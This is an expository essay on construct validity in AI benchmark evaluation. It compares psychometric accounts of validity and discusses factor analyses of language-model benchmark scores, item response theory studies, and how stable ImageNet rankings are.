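The auxiliary conditions matter when researchers use models' failures to learn about a task. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used survey data on more than 4,200 American families to predict how children were faring at 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. This would show that young people's lives are unpredictable only if the teams' methods came close to the best possible and the survey had recorded everything that matters. Researchers who later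 interviewed 40 of the children and their families found a girl whose grades were better than predicted because of strong support from outside her immediate family, which the survey had not asked about. Freiesleben and Zezulka draw the weaker conclusion that predictions of this kind are likely to be poor overall, particularly for young and marginalised people.

### A real attribute that causes the scores

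*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that both approaches address the wrong question. It holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. On this account, checking networks and weighing arguments are parts of validation, which is how researchers find out whether a test is valid, but they do not make it valid.

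Borsboom gives two examples to show that correlation without causation is not enough for measurement. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning both depend on how far away and how severe the discharge is, so the two could correlate perfectly, but recording the thunder would not measure the lightning.

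Borsboom's causal claim is that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their IQ scores, not that John's intelligence causes John's score. For the reasoning test, this means that models differ in how well they reason and that their scores differ partly because of it. On this account, a test is either valid or not, and how well it measures is a separate question. SWE-bench Verified could therefore count as a valid test of programming skill despite its broken items, as long as there is such a skill and differences in it cause some of the differences in scores.

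### One score, three verdicts

The accounts agree about a model that has memorised the answer key. They disagree in less simple cases.

Imagine that 50 models take the reasoning test along with tests of related abilities, and every correlation matches what the theory of reasoning predicts. But the models differ only in how many worked solutions their training data contained, and having more of them raises scores on all the tests. A follower of Cronbach and Meehl would provisionally accept the 90% score as a measure of reasoning, until a further prediction failed. For Borsboom, the test is invalid, whatever anyone believes about it. A follower of Kane might accept the score as a forecast of results on similar tests, but would want separate evidence before accepting a claim about performance on unfamiliar problems.

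Suppose a new test picks up real differences in reasoning, but nobody yet has a theory of reasoning in language models or a second test to compare it with. The test is already valid in Borsboom's sense. Cronbach and Meehl would not yet let anyone call it valid, because they require a theoretical network before validation can start. Kane's procedure would allow a modest claim about performance on further items of the same sort.

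Finally, suppose a hospital picks the model that scored 90% to talk to patients' relatives, and the model reasons well but upsets people. On the causal account, the test was valid and the hospital made a bad decision in using it this way. Messick would say that this use of the score was not valid, because nobody had shown that reasoning was what the job required.

The first case is the most awkward for AI research, because nobody could detect the fault from the correlations. As a way forward, Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes by which an attribute affects the scores, rather than its relations with other attributes.

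### The case for networks in language models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits current research on language models best. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. People who read that a model "reasons" take the word as they would for a person and expect related abilities, so researchers who use it have to make clear what it means.
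2. The causal account requires that reasoning exist in the model as an attribute. In people, such attributes are at least plausibly connected to biological and cognitive mechanisms. In a language model, it is unclear what having the attribute would amount to, over and above behaving in the corresponding way.
3. The argument-based account avoids this commitment but gives little help in working out what reasoning is.
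4. A nomological network gives the word a meaning without any claim that reasoning exists as a thing inside the model.
5. Researchers can build and test a sufficiently rich network for language models.

The third premise is correct, but it doesn't make the argument-based account a rival. Kane himself thinks that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network, and in Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme it would belong under content validity. Freiesleben mentions proposals to combine the accounts and expects arguments about use to matter more once researchers have better theories of what models can do.

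A defender of the causal account could respond to the second premise by no longer attributing capacities to language models at all. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because the vocabulary helps people describe and predict what models do. The defender could instead identify a capacity with the behaviour itself, but behaviour on one test does not cause behaviour on another, so little of the causal account would remain. Borsboom could also reply that the difficulty of establishing that an attribute exists is a problem for validation and does not affect the definition of validity. That seems right, but a definition that nobody can yet apply is not much use to someone designing a benchmark.

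For the network, Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists derived from the correlations among people's scores on many ability tests. Its bottom level contains narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or solving a syllogism. The middle level contains broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, processing speed and long-term retrieval. The top level is a single general factor, g, which accounts for the positive correlations among the broad abilities.

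A benchmark designer would first specify this network and then build a test for each narrow task. Each test should represent its task well, agree with other tests of the same task, and predict any practical outcome it is supposed to stand for. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the reasoning tests, so the 90% would be only one of the scores in that average. The designer would then check across many models whether reasoning scores rise with working memory scores, as the network predicts, and are unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. Finally, the designer would resolve any conflicts.

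Borsboom would not call such an average a measurement. He treats composites such as socio-economic status, which combines income, education and neighbourhood, as indexes that people construct for a purpose. Freiesleben can accept that, since on the nomological account a benchmark measures reasoning only relative to a chosen network.

### Whether correlations can fix a construct

Borsboom objects mainly to the fourth premise. Suppose a theory says that intelligence correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, and an IQ test correlates 0.5 with a knowledge test and −0.4 with months spent in prison. The test fits the theory, but so would tests of many other things, perhaps conscientiousness or a comfortable upbringing. Borsboom argues that no network in psychology is detailed enough to single out one construct.

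Freiesleben replies that this is a fault of psychology's sparse networks. Psychologists can't keep the same people in the laboratory for hundreds of tests, whereas running more benchmarks on the same models is easy. The number of correlations grows quickly, from 45 with 10 tests to 4,950 with 100, and a richer pattern of correlations rules out more alternatives.

But each of those correlations is calculated across models, so adding tests does not increase the sample size. With 30 models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73, however many other tests the researcher adds. Even that interval assumes the 30 models are independent cases, and many models are closely related and have overlapping training data. A network of correlations also cannot distinguish two quantities that correlate perfectly, such as thunder and lightning, because each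 has exactly the same correlation with everything else.

Freiesleben accepts that coherence between the network and the scores falls short of Borsboom's standard, but calls it at least a necessary condition, because any causal structure would produce systematic correlations. But a valid measure produces correlations only when the things measured differ in the attribute. In another of Borsboom's examples, the rods are all the same length, so readings from a good metre stick correlate with nothing. Similarly, when all the leading models score about 95% on a test, its correlations with other tests can weaken even though the test is as sensitive to the capacity as before.

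Cronbach and Meehl's own paper contains a better reply to Borsboom. Their network included more than correlations, since they also recommended observing how people arrive at their answers and intervening to see what changes. In one of their examples, the intervention is coaching. If it improves pupils' thinking at school as well as their scores, the higher scores support the test as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure. A developer can similarly train one copy of a model on reasoning items, leave another copy alone, and see what else improves. Experiments like this could expose the worked-solutions case above, and they are far easier with models than with pupils. They also turn some of the network's laws into causal ones, which brings the nomological account closer to Borsboom's than Freiesleben's presentation suggests.

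### A network built for people

Every correlation behind the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model comes from human test-takers. Freiesleben admits that applying it to language models is a considerable assumption, but starts with it for two reasons. The model is mature and well supported, and using it keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to the one readers will assume.

Some studies that Freiesleben cites already suggest a mismatch, because they found language models that score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, two abilities that are closely correlated in people. There is no obvious reason to expect that correlation in systems whose developers can train one skill hard and ignore another. Correlations among models may reflect what companies chose to work on in a given year, and may change when their priorities do.

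The second reason for adopting the human network becomes a problem here. Keeping the network preserves the familiar meaning of "reasoning", but the models may not fit it. If researchers revise the network to suit the models, the fit improves, but readers who hear that a model reasons will still expect it to have a good working memory. Cronbach and Meehl stated explicitly that altering the network amounts to redefining the construct. A revised network may well be useful for science, but a benchmark based on it would need a different label or a warning about which usual expectations no longer hold.

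### When theory and scores disagree

Pierre Duhem and, later, Willard Van Orman Quine argued that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. Scientists derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with many other assumptions, so if the prediction fails, they cannot tell by logic alone which of these is false. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study was badly designed.

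All three explanations are possible when a model scores high on reasoning and low on working memory. The reasoning items may reward recall of similar problems from training. The working-memory test may work differently for a system that can look back at its whole input. Or language models may be able to reason well without good working memory. A fourth possibility is that the models are good at something other than reasoning. It is hard to see what data could distinguish this from the third, because if the network defines reasoning, choosing between them is partly a decision about how to use the word.

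Freiesleben recommends doubting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for now, and benchmarks can be checked without a theory of reasoning. OpenAI's engineers, for example, found the broken tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading them. As a permanent rule, though, it would put too much blame on the tests, because the evidence for the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model comes from people rather than AI systems. If several independently built tests of reasoning and working memory passed such inspections and still showed the same mismatch, the theory would be more likely to be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl also require new data after any change to the test or the theory. Otherwise a researcher could adjust the benchmarks until they agreed with the network, and that agreement would not be evidence.

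### Could a model's internals rescue the causal account?

The causal account would look more attractive if researchers could find the attribute inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the internal components that produce a neural network's behaviour. Freiesleben judges that its successes mostly concern narrow matters, such as the location of Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition, and that nobody has convincingly mapped anything as broad as reasoning.

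For narrow constructs such as addition, finding the mechanism inside a model may be enough to get started. If researchers know how a model adds, and disabling that mechanism ruins its sums and little else, then the mechanism affects its score on an addition test. But Borsboom's condition concerns differences between test-takers, so researchers would also have to find the mechanism in several models and show that differences in it account for differences in scores. Disabling a component in a single model cannot show this. The components that let a model read a question, for example, are necessary for every correct answer, but they are not what people mean by reasoning, and models may hardly differ in them.

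Broad constructs raise a further difficulty because a model's internal components are not labelled. To recognise one as responsible for reasoning, researchers would have to know roughly what it should do. They might expect it to contribute to sequences, syllogisms and planning, for example, but not to vocabulary. That description is part of a nomological network. Researchers could then look for evidence that correlations cannot provide, such as whether models with higher scores share a better general procedure or only remember more solutions. Failing to find such a component would be harder to interpret, because the capacity might be absent or might be spread across the whole model. Psychologists have worked with g for decades and still disagree about whether it is a real attribute of people.

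## What correlations among benchmark scores can show

The evidence for g begins with the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers have calculated the same kind of correlations for language models, treating each model as a test-taker. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is high and positive when models that score above average on one benchmark also tend to score above average on another.

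*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes how scores on a valid test should correlate with scores on other tests. They should correlate with scores on tests of the same capacity (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other capacities (discriminant validity). A reasoning test, for example, is meant to measure something other than knowledge. If it always ranks models in the same order as a knowledge test, the scores provide no evidence that the two tests measure different capacities.

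### Two capacities in two formats

Every test measures a trait by some method, and scores on two tests can correlate because the tests share either one. Two multiple-choice tests may correlate because both require reasoning, or because some models are better than others at eliminating wrong options. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Campbell and Fiske call the resulting table of correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is an invented example, with each test's reliability in brackets.

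| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, open answer | Knowledge, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.64 | (0.88) | | |
| Reasoning, open answer | 0.72 | 0.40 | (0.80) | |
| Knowledge, open answer | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.58 | (0.84) |

The evidence of convergence is the correlation of 0.72 between the two reasoning tests and 0.66 between the two knowledge tests. Campbell and Fiske want these values to be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further study. They should also exceed the correlations between tests that share neither capacity nor format, which are 0.40 and 0.38. A harder requirement is to exceed the correlations between tests of different capacities in the same format, which are 0.64 and 0.58. The reasoning correlation meets this comfortably, but the knowledge correlation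 is only 0.02 above the higher of the two. Finally, the capacities should show the same pattern of correlations whichever formats the researcher compares, but checking this takes at least three capacities.

The table also shows the effect of format. Multiple-choice reasoning correlates 0.64 with knowledge tested in the same format but only 0.38 with knowledge tested in the other, and if the tests are about equally reliable, the shared format explains the difference. If the two reasoning tests had correlated 0.50 instead of 0.72, a researcher with only those tests might have reported the result as respectable evidence of validity. But the full table would show that the multiple-choice reasoning test correlated more strongly with the multiple-choice knowledge test, at 0.64, than with the other reasoning test.

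Campbell and Fiske found few such tables in the literature, and most were discouraging. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with scores on a word-association test of courtesy.

High correlations with tests of something else can also count against a test's validity. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. But recognition of mental states correlated 0.47 with a vocabulary test, and sense of humour 0.48 with a comprehension test. These correlations give no evidence that social intelligence is a separate ability. Campbell and Fiske later rearranged them, treating comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content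 as the method, and found some evidence of validity for both traits. Whether a feature of a test counts as trait or method depends on what the tester wants to measure.

Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a range of cases in between. Two multiple-choice benchmarks built from similar exams are near the reliability end of that range, so even a correlation of 0.9 between them is weak evidence about what either measures.

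### Correcting for random error

Random error lowers every correlation in such a table. In the notation used for reliability, X = T + E. If the errors on two tests are independent of each other and of the stable parts, they increase the spread of the scores without making them vary together. The correction for attenuation estimates the correlation between the stable parts by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

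$$r_{T_X T_Y} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_{XX}\, r_{YY}}}$$

For the two reasoning tests, the corrected correlation is 0.72 divided by √(0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.85. Random errors therefore explain some, but not all, of the disagreement between them. The researcher has to correct the other correlations too, because those between different capacities also rise. For example, the correlation between reasoning and knowledge in multiple-choice format rises from 0.64 to 0.72.

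The formula removes only E, so an irrelevant skill that affects both tests still inflates the corrected correlation. The result also depends on which reliability goes into the formula. A model that gives identical answers on every run has no random error across runs, but its score would still change with a fresh set of questions. If the reliability estimates are too low, the corrected correlation will be too high. With reliabilities of 0.70 for both tests, the 0.72 would become 1.03, which is impossible for a correlation. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026) proposes first estimating each trait from several indicators and then applying Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to the correlations between those estimates.

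### From many correlations to a few factors

Twelve benchmarks have 66 correlations between them, too many to judge by eye. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations. With a single factor f, a model's standardised score on benchmark j is

$$x_j = \lambda_j f + e_j$$

where λ, the loading, is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and e is everything peculiar to that benchmark, including noise. The correlation between two benchmarks is then the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, give correlations of 0.63, 0.54 and 0.42. The analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. The variance that benchmarks share through the factors is their common variance.

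If one factor reproduces the correlations poorly, the researcher adds more. A widely used stopping rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The researcher can also rotate the factors, which redistributes variance among them without changing the fit. The researcher then names each factor after the benchmarks that load on it, but these names are an interpretation and not part of the result.

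Principal component analysis looks similar but produces weighted sums of the scores. Borsboom (2006) points out that such a sum cannot cause the scores, because the scores determine it.

Nearly all benchmark scores correlate positively across language models. Kearns reports that the average correlation between tasks was 0.56 in a study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, and 0.73 in a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac. Ilić and Gignac first tried to sort the tests into categories from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human cognitive abilities, but they could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor, on which every test loaded and which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Freiesleben later proposed the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model as a starting point for benchmark design. The poor fit is evidence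 against applying that model directly to language models, although the dozen existing tests may have represented its categories badly.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and concluded that current reporting practice underestimates how strongly benchmarks are related. They also found that some items depend on one another more than their shared ability would explain. A test with many such items provides less independent evidence than its length suggests.

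These high correlations support convergent validity but count against discriminant validity. Kearns observes that if a mathematics benchmark correlates no more strongly with other mathematics benchmarks than with a history quiz, the scores are no evidence of a distinct mathematical capacity.

### Adding model size

Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflected size. The number of parameters in a language model, the values that training adjusts, predicts many of its scores, and ordinary factor analysis ignores it. Another approach, called observational scaling laws, does relate capabilities to scale, but it extracts them with principal components, which leave no room for the quirks of a single benchmark. Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In simplified form, for model j and task i,

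$$\theta_j = w \log n_j + u_j, \qquad \log\frac{b_{ij}-c_i}{1-b_{ij}} = \lambda_i^{\top}\theta_j + e_{ij}$$

Here n is the number of parameters and θ is a list of capacities, each of which rises with size at its own rate w. u is the part of each capacity that size does not explain. On the right, b is the score and c is the score expected from guessing. The logarithm stretches the scale near the top and bottom, where a real improvement may barely change the percentage.

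Kearns applied the structured model to the scores of 4,395 AI models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles that includes tracking shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, one general factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning that requires some grasp of meaning, and keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory and stood in for model size.

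Another of Kearns's results undermines that conclusion. An analysis that used the stretched scale but left out size produced almost the same three factors, which accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variance. The dominant factor disappeared when the scale changed, and adding size made little difference.

Kearns also tested how well the estimated capacities predict scores on a new task. Kearns left out each task in turn and estimated capacities from the other 18, then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to relate it to those capacities and predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about 18% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The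 difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task about the sequence of events in a person's day. The evidence for an advantage over size alone is much stronger, because the structured model had the lower error on all 19 tasks. Scores on other tasks therefore provide information about a model beyond its size.

### Release date and paid work

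Because developers of leading models often keep the number of parameters secret, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release date instead. It analyzed scores that the company Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026, covering 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they represent paid professional work or multi-step tasks, such as handling a bank's customer requests. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

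Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. The second had two parts, which have separate rows here.

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Met |
| That factor follows release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | R² of 0.505 | Met |
| Removing the date trend shrinks it | A fall of at least 15 points | A fall of 14.9 points, to 59.6% | Failed |
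| Economic benchmarks form their own factor once the date trend is gone | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load at least 0.40 and more than on any other | Parallel analysis keeps only one factor in all | Failed |
| Several factors predict omitted economic scores better than one index | An improvement whose 95% interval excludes zero, and gains on most of the four | Squared error falls by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055) | Met with linear methods |

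R² is the share of the variation in the factor that release date accounts for, which here is about half. Zhu removed the trend by predicting each benchmark's scores from release date and analysing what was left over. The fall missed the threshold by 0.1 points, which means little because the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points. Zhu still reports the hypothesis as failed, because the main analysis in the plan was the one using the configurations.

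For the last hypothesis, Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks, including the remaining economic ones, using either their average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in economic scores and the factors explained 81%. The factors lost this advantage when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which predicted these scores less accurately overall. With linear methods, the factors' advantage was at least as large for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so it isn't evidence that economic tasks are special.

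Extra factors improve predictions even though parallel analysis keeps only one, because a pattern too weak to pass that test can still make predictions slightly more accurate. To be kept, a second factor had to account for more than 1.57 benchmarks' worth of variance, the level that random data can reach with 96 cases. It accounted for 0.91. Zhu recommends running both kinds of test on a new benchmark and stating which one it passed.

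The three-factor solution is exploratory, since no stopping rule selected it, and its factor names should be treated with caution. All four economic benchmarks load on the factor Zhu describes as "agentic and work-realistic", at between 0.50 and 1.01, but so does AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises false answers. It loads at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks.

Stretching the scale broke up the dominant factor in Kearns's data, but in Zhu's data it raised the dominant factor's share of the variance from 74.5% to 91.8%. Zhu calculates the share before rotating the factors, which favours a large first factor. The two studies also used different models and benchmarks. The size of a general factor therefore depends a good deal on the analyst's choices, but all of these studies found positive correlations among benchmark scores.

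### Questions that call for more than one capacity

An analysis of total scores treats each benchmark as a unit, although its questions may call for different things. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, looks at single questions instead. It builds on item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. With two capacities, a common form of the model gives the probability of a correct answer as

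$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)]}$$

where the θs are a model's levels of the two capacities, the a's are how much the question depends on each, and d is its difficulty. Take a question with both a's at 1 and d at 2. A model with levels of 2 and 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and so does a model with levels of 0 and 2. A benchmark made up of such questions would give the two models about the same score for opposite reasons.

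Ai2 used a program to analyze 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without giving it information about what each benchmark was for. The program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. Most benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but some did not. BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers often group with safety benchmarks, was much more closely related to reasoning than to safety. One of its questions concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who is who before any stereotype can affect its answer. HarmBench mostly tests whether models comply with harmful requests, but its requests for copyrighted song lyrics were much less closely related to safety than its other questions.

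WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model scores well by refusing or failing to provide it. Models that reasoned better scored lower, so a model can get a good "safety" score because it lacks the knowledge.

It is not surprising that the program found safety and reasoning dimensions, since Ai2 had chosen ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning ones. Ai2 found the same two dimensions whenever it repeated the analysis, which is evidence that the fitting is stable, but not that other models or benchmarks would produce them. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI data differ from the data for which psychologists developed these methods. There are usually fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. With 100 models, the program has only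 100 answers to each question, so its results are more reliable for groups of questions than for single questions.

### From a factor to a capacity

The dominant factor summarises differences between models. Calling it "general ability" suggests something inside each model, which the analysis does not support. Borsboom's causal claim about IQ likewise concerned only differences between people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that conclusions about processes within one person require a statistical model that includes those processes. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a variable has to act within individuals to be a cause at all. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind these models. Whoever is right about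 causation, a table with one row of scores per model contains no observations of what happens inside any of them.

A general factor can arise without any general mechanism. In a hypothetical case, every model consists of twelve separate modules, one for each benchmark, with nothing in common. Developers with larger budgets build better modules of every kind, so that budget correlates 0.9 with each score. If the modules otherwise vary independently, any two benchmarks will correlate 0.81, and factor analysis will find a single factor with loadings of 0.9. That factor is the developer's budget, which is not part of any model. Training data could also produce such a factor, as with the 50 imaginary models that differed only in how many worked solutions they were trained on.

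Even when two skills improve together across models, improving one might worsen the other within a single model. For example, training a model further on mathematics could make it worse at recalling facts.

A general capacity may still exist even if benchmark scores correlate strongly with model size or release date. Schoolchildren's vocabulary and arithmetic scores both rise with age, and the older children really do know more. Larger or newer models may likewise score higher because they have more of some general capacity. In that case, adjusting for size or date removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure. Zhu acknowledges that adjusting for date removes real progress along with any other effect of date. To justify dismissing the general factor, Kearns would need evidence that size raises scores by some route other than a general capacity, and correlations cannot provide it.

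A coaching experiment of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described could show whether a model's skills are separate. It would compare copies of a single model, with and without extra training on arithmetic. In one of the imaginary modular models, the training would improve only arithmetic.

### Statistics without a theory

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, raise a broader objection to validating tests through correlations. They study well-being questionnaires, and they agree that a measure should fit everything known about its construct, including the surrounding theory. But they argue that in practice researchers check the statistics and avoid the theory.

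The standard for a plausible correlation is loose enough that two measures of the same thing can meet it with different correlations. Ratings of life satisfaction follow income and other material conditions more closely, while reports of daily feelings follow more closely whether people have friends to count on and are treated with respect. Both patterns look reasonable for a measure of well-being. Deciding which measure is better requires a view about what well-being is, which more correlations can't provide.

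Statistics can also determine what a test contains. The designers of PANAS, a popular questionnaire about mood, started with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to cut it to 20. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but not joy, sadness or anxiety. Alexandrova and Haybron suggest that the questionnaire measures roughly how many of the 20 words apply to a person. They ask researchers to explain, at least briefly, why what they measure matters for well-being.

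Feest (2020), in *Construct validity in psychological tests*, gives statistics a larger role. On this view, validity comes in degrees, and a test can have some validity for a construct that is still vague or that it covers only in part. If two kinds of test have distinct sources of variance, that is a reason to look for two constructs, even if nobody can yet describe them well. Feest agrees that this supports only a weak claim and that researchers also have to debate what their tests are meant to measure. Stone (2019), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, separates the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct. A defender of PANAS could use this distinction to argue that the test measures its own construct well, whether or not that construct is important. But if researchers use it to measure emotional well-being, leaving out joy and anxiety is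 a fault in the test.

Both the complaint and Feest's reply apply to benchmarks. BenchMIRT can show that BBQ's questions depend heavily on reasoning, which is useful to know even without a finished theory of bias. Whether that is a defect depends on whether bias, as BBQ's designers understand it, includes jumping to conclusions that careful reasoning would avoid. Zhu stated in advance which benchmarks should form a factor, so the study is less open to the charge of adjusting expectations to fit the results. But Zhu grouped those benchmarks by the work they represent, without a theory of the capacities involved. Producing a professional report and changing a bank customer's details are both paid work, but that is no reason to expect them to draw on the same capacity. The failure to find an economic factor is therefore poor evidence against any particular theory of what models can do.

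## When a score is used only to rank or to forecast

An insurer choosing among five language models to sort claims wants to know which will do it best, and may not care whether any of them reasons. A benchmark could help it choose even if nobody can name the capacity behind the scores. On this view, a benchmark is good enough if its rankings hold in other settings or its scores predict outcomes that people care about. Employers already use ability tests this way, without having to decide whether g, the proposed general factor of intelligence, exists.

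### Two kinds of prediction

Criterion validity is how well test scores predict an outcome outside the test, called the criterion. Psychologists usually report it as the correlation between score and criterion across test-takers.

Machine learning researchers also call a model's answers predictions, so a model that labels a photograph "schnauzer" has predicted the label. How often those predictions are right differs from how well the model's score predicts what it will do later.

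Suppose five models answer 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70% of a test's questions correctly, and later sort 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50% of real claims correctly. The scores forecast the models' performance perfectly, even though the best model gets half the claims wrong. Now suppose five other models all score 99% on the test and then sort anywhere from 40 to 90% of the claims correctly. Their test scores are useless for choosing between them.

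A ranking also carries over from the test to the criterion more easily than a level does. If s is a model's score and c its result on the criterion, the ranking carries over whenever c = g(s) for some increasing function g, even if nobody knows g. To forecast c, the insurer has to know g. In the first example g(s) = s − 20, so an insurer that used the scores as forecasts of c would pick the right model but overestimate its result by 20 points.

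### ImageNet, collected twice

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second ImageNet test set to check both the rankings and the levels of models' scores. They took photographs from Flickr, the same website as the originals, uploaded in about the same period. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk checked the labels under the original instructions. No developer had been able to tune a model on the resulting 10,000 new images.

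Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. On the more lenient top-5 measure, which accepts a model's answer if any of its five guesses matches the label, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, which corresponds to about five years of progress in the field. But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, came 64th on both sets. A straight line describes the relation well:

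$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Some of the models that changed rank had scores too close to tell apart. The model that ranked first on the original images came third on the new ones, and the model that had ranked fourth came first, but both scored 72.2%.

Chance cannot explain the drop, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. Years of tuning against the original images could explain it, but then newer models should have lost the most, since they had more of that tuning. They lost slightly less than older models. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were a little harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. Their argument against tuning is good but doesn't rule out a small effect, because a harder test tends to lower a 55% score by more points than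 an 83% score even without tuning.

The order of ImageNet models has persisted through much larger changes. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe ImageNot, a dataset designed to be unlike ImageNet. Six learning algorithms that had brought progress on ImageNet produced similar gains when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot. Rankings also largely agree across scoring rules, even though the top-5 rule can give strange results. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full credit, while a list with two other kinds of schnauzer and an Irish terrier earns none. The gaps between models are less stable, and they shrank when experts listed every correct label for each image.

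ImageNet supported the claim that one model classified images better than another, but not the claim that a model was right 83% of the time. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the rankings sufficient for tracking engineering progress.

### Hardt's defence, and its limits for language models

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the fullest case for benchmarks as ranking devices. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the usual complaints, including that benchmarks invite gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. In an essay introducing the book, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he accepts them all. He also points out that researchers put test sets on the internet, ignoring statisticians' advice to lock them away. He explains the field's continued progress by arguing that its "primary scientific export" was rankings,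 which replicate even though accuracies do not. In the introduction to an October interview, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The magazine says he now considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

Rankings of language models are less stable than rankings on ImageNet were. ImageNet's competitors mostly learned from the same training images, whereas developers of language models choose their own training data and often keep it secret. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish contamination from training on the test task, which means adding material relevant to the kind of task being tested to the training data. They do not regard this as cheating, but it distorts comparisons because a weaker model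 can score higher if it was trained on more of this material.

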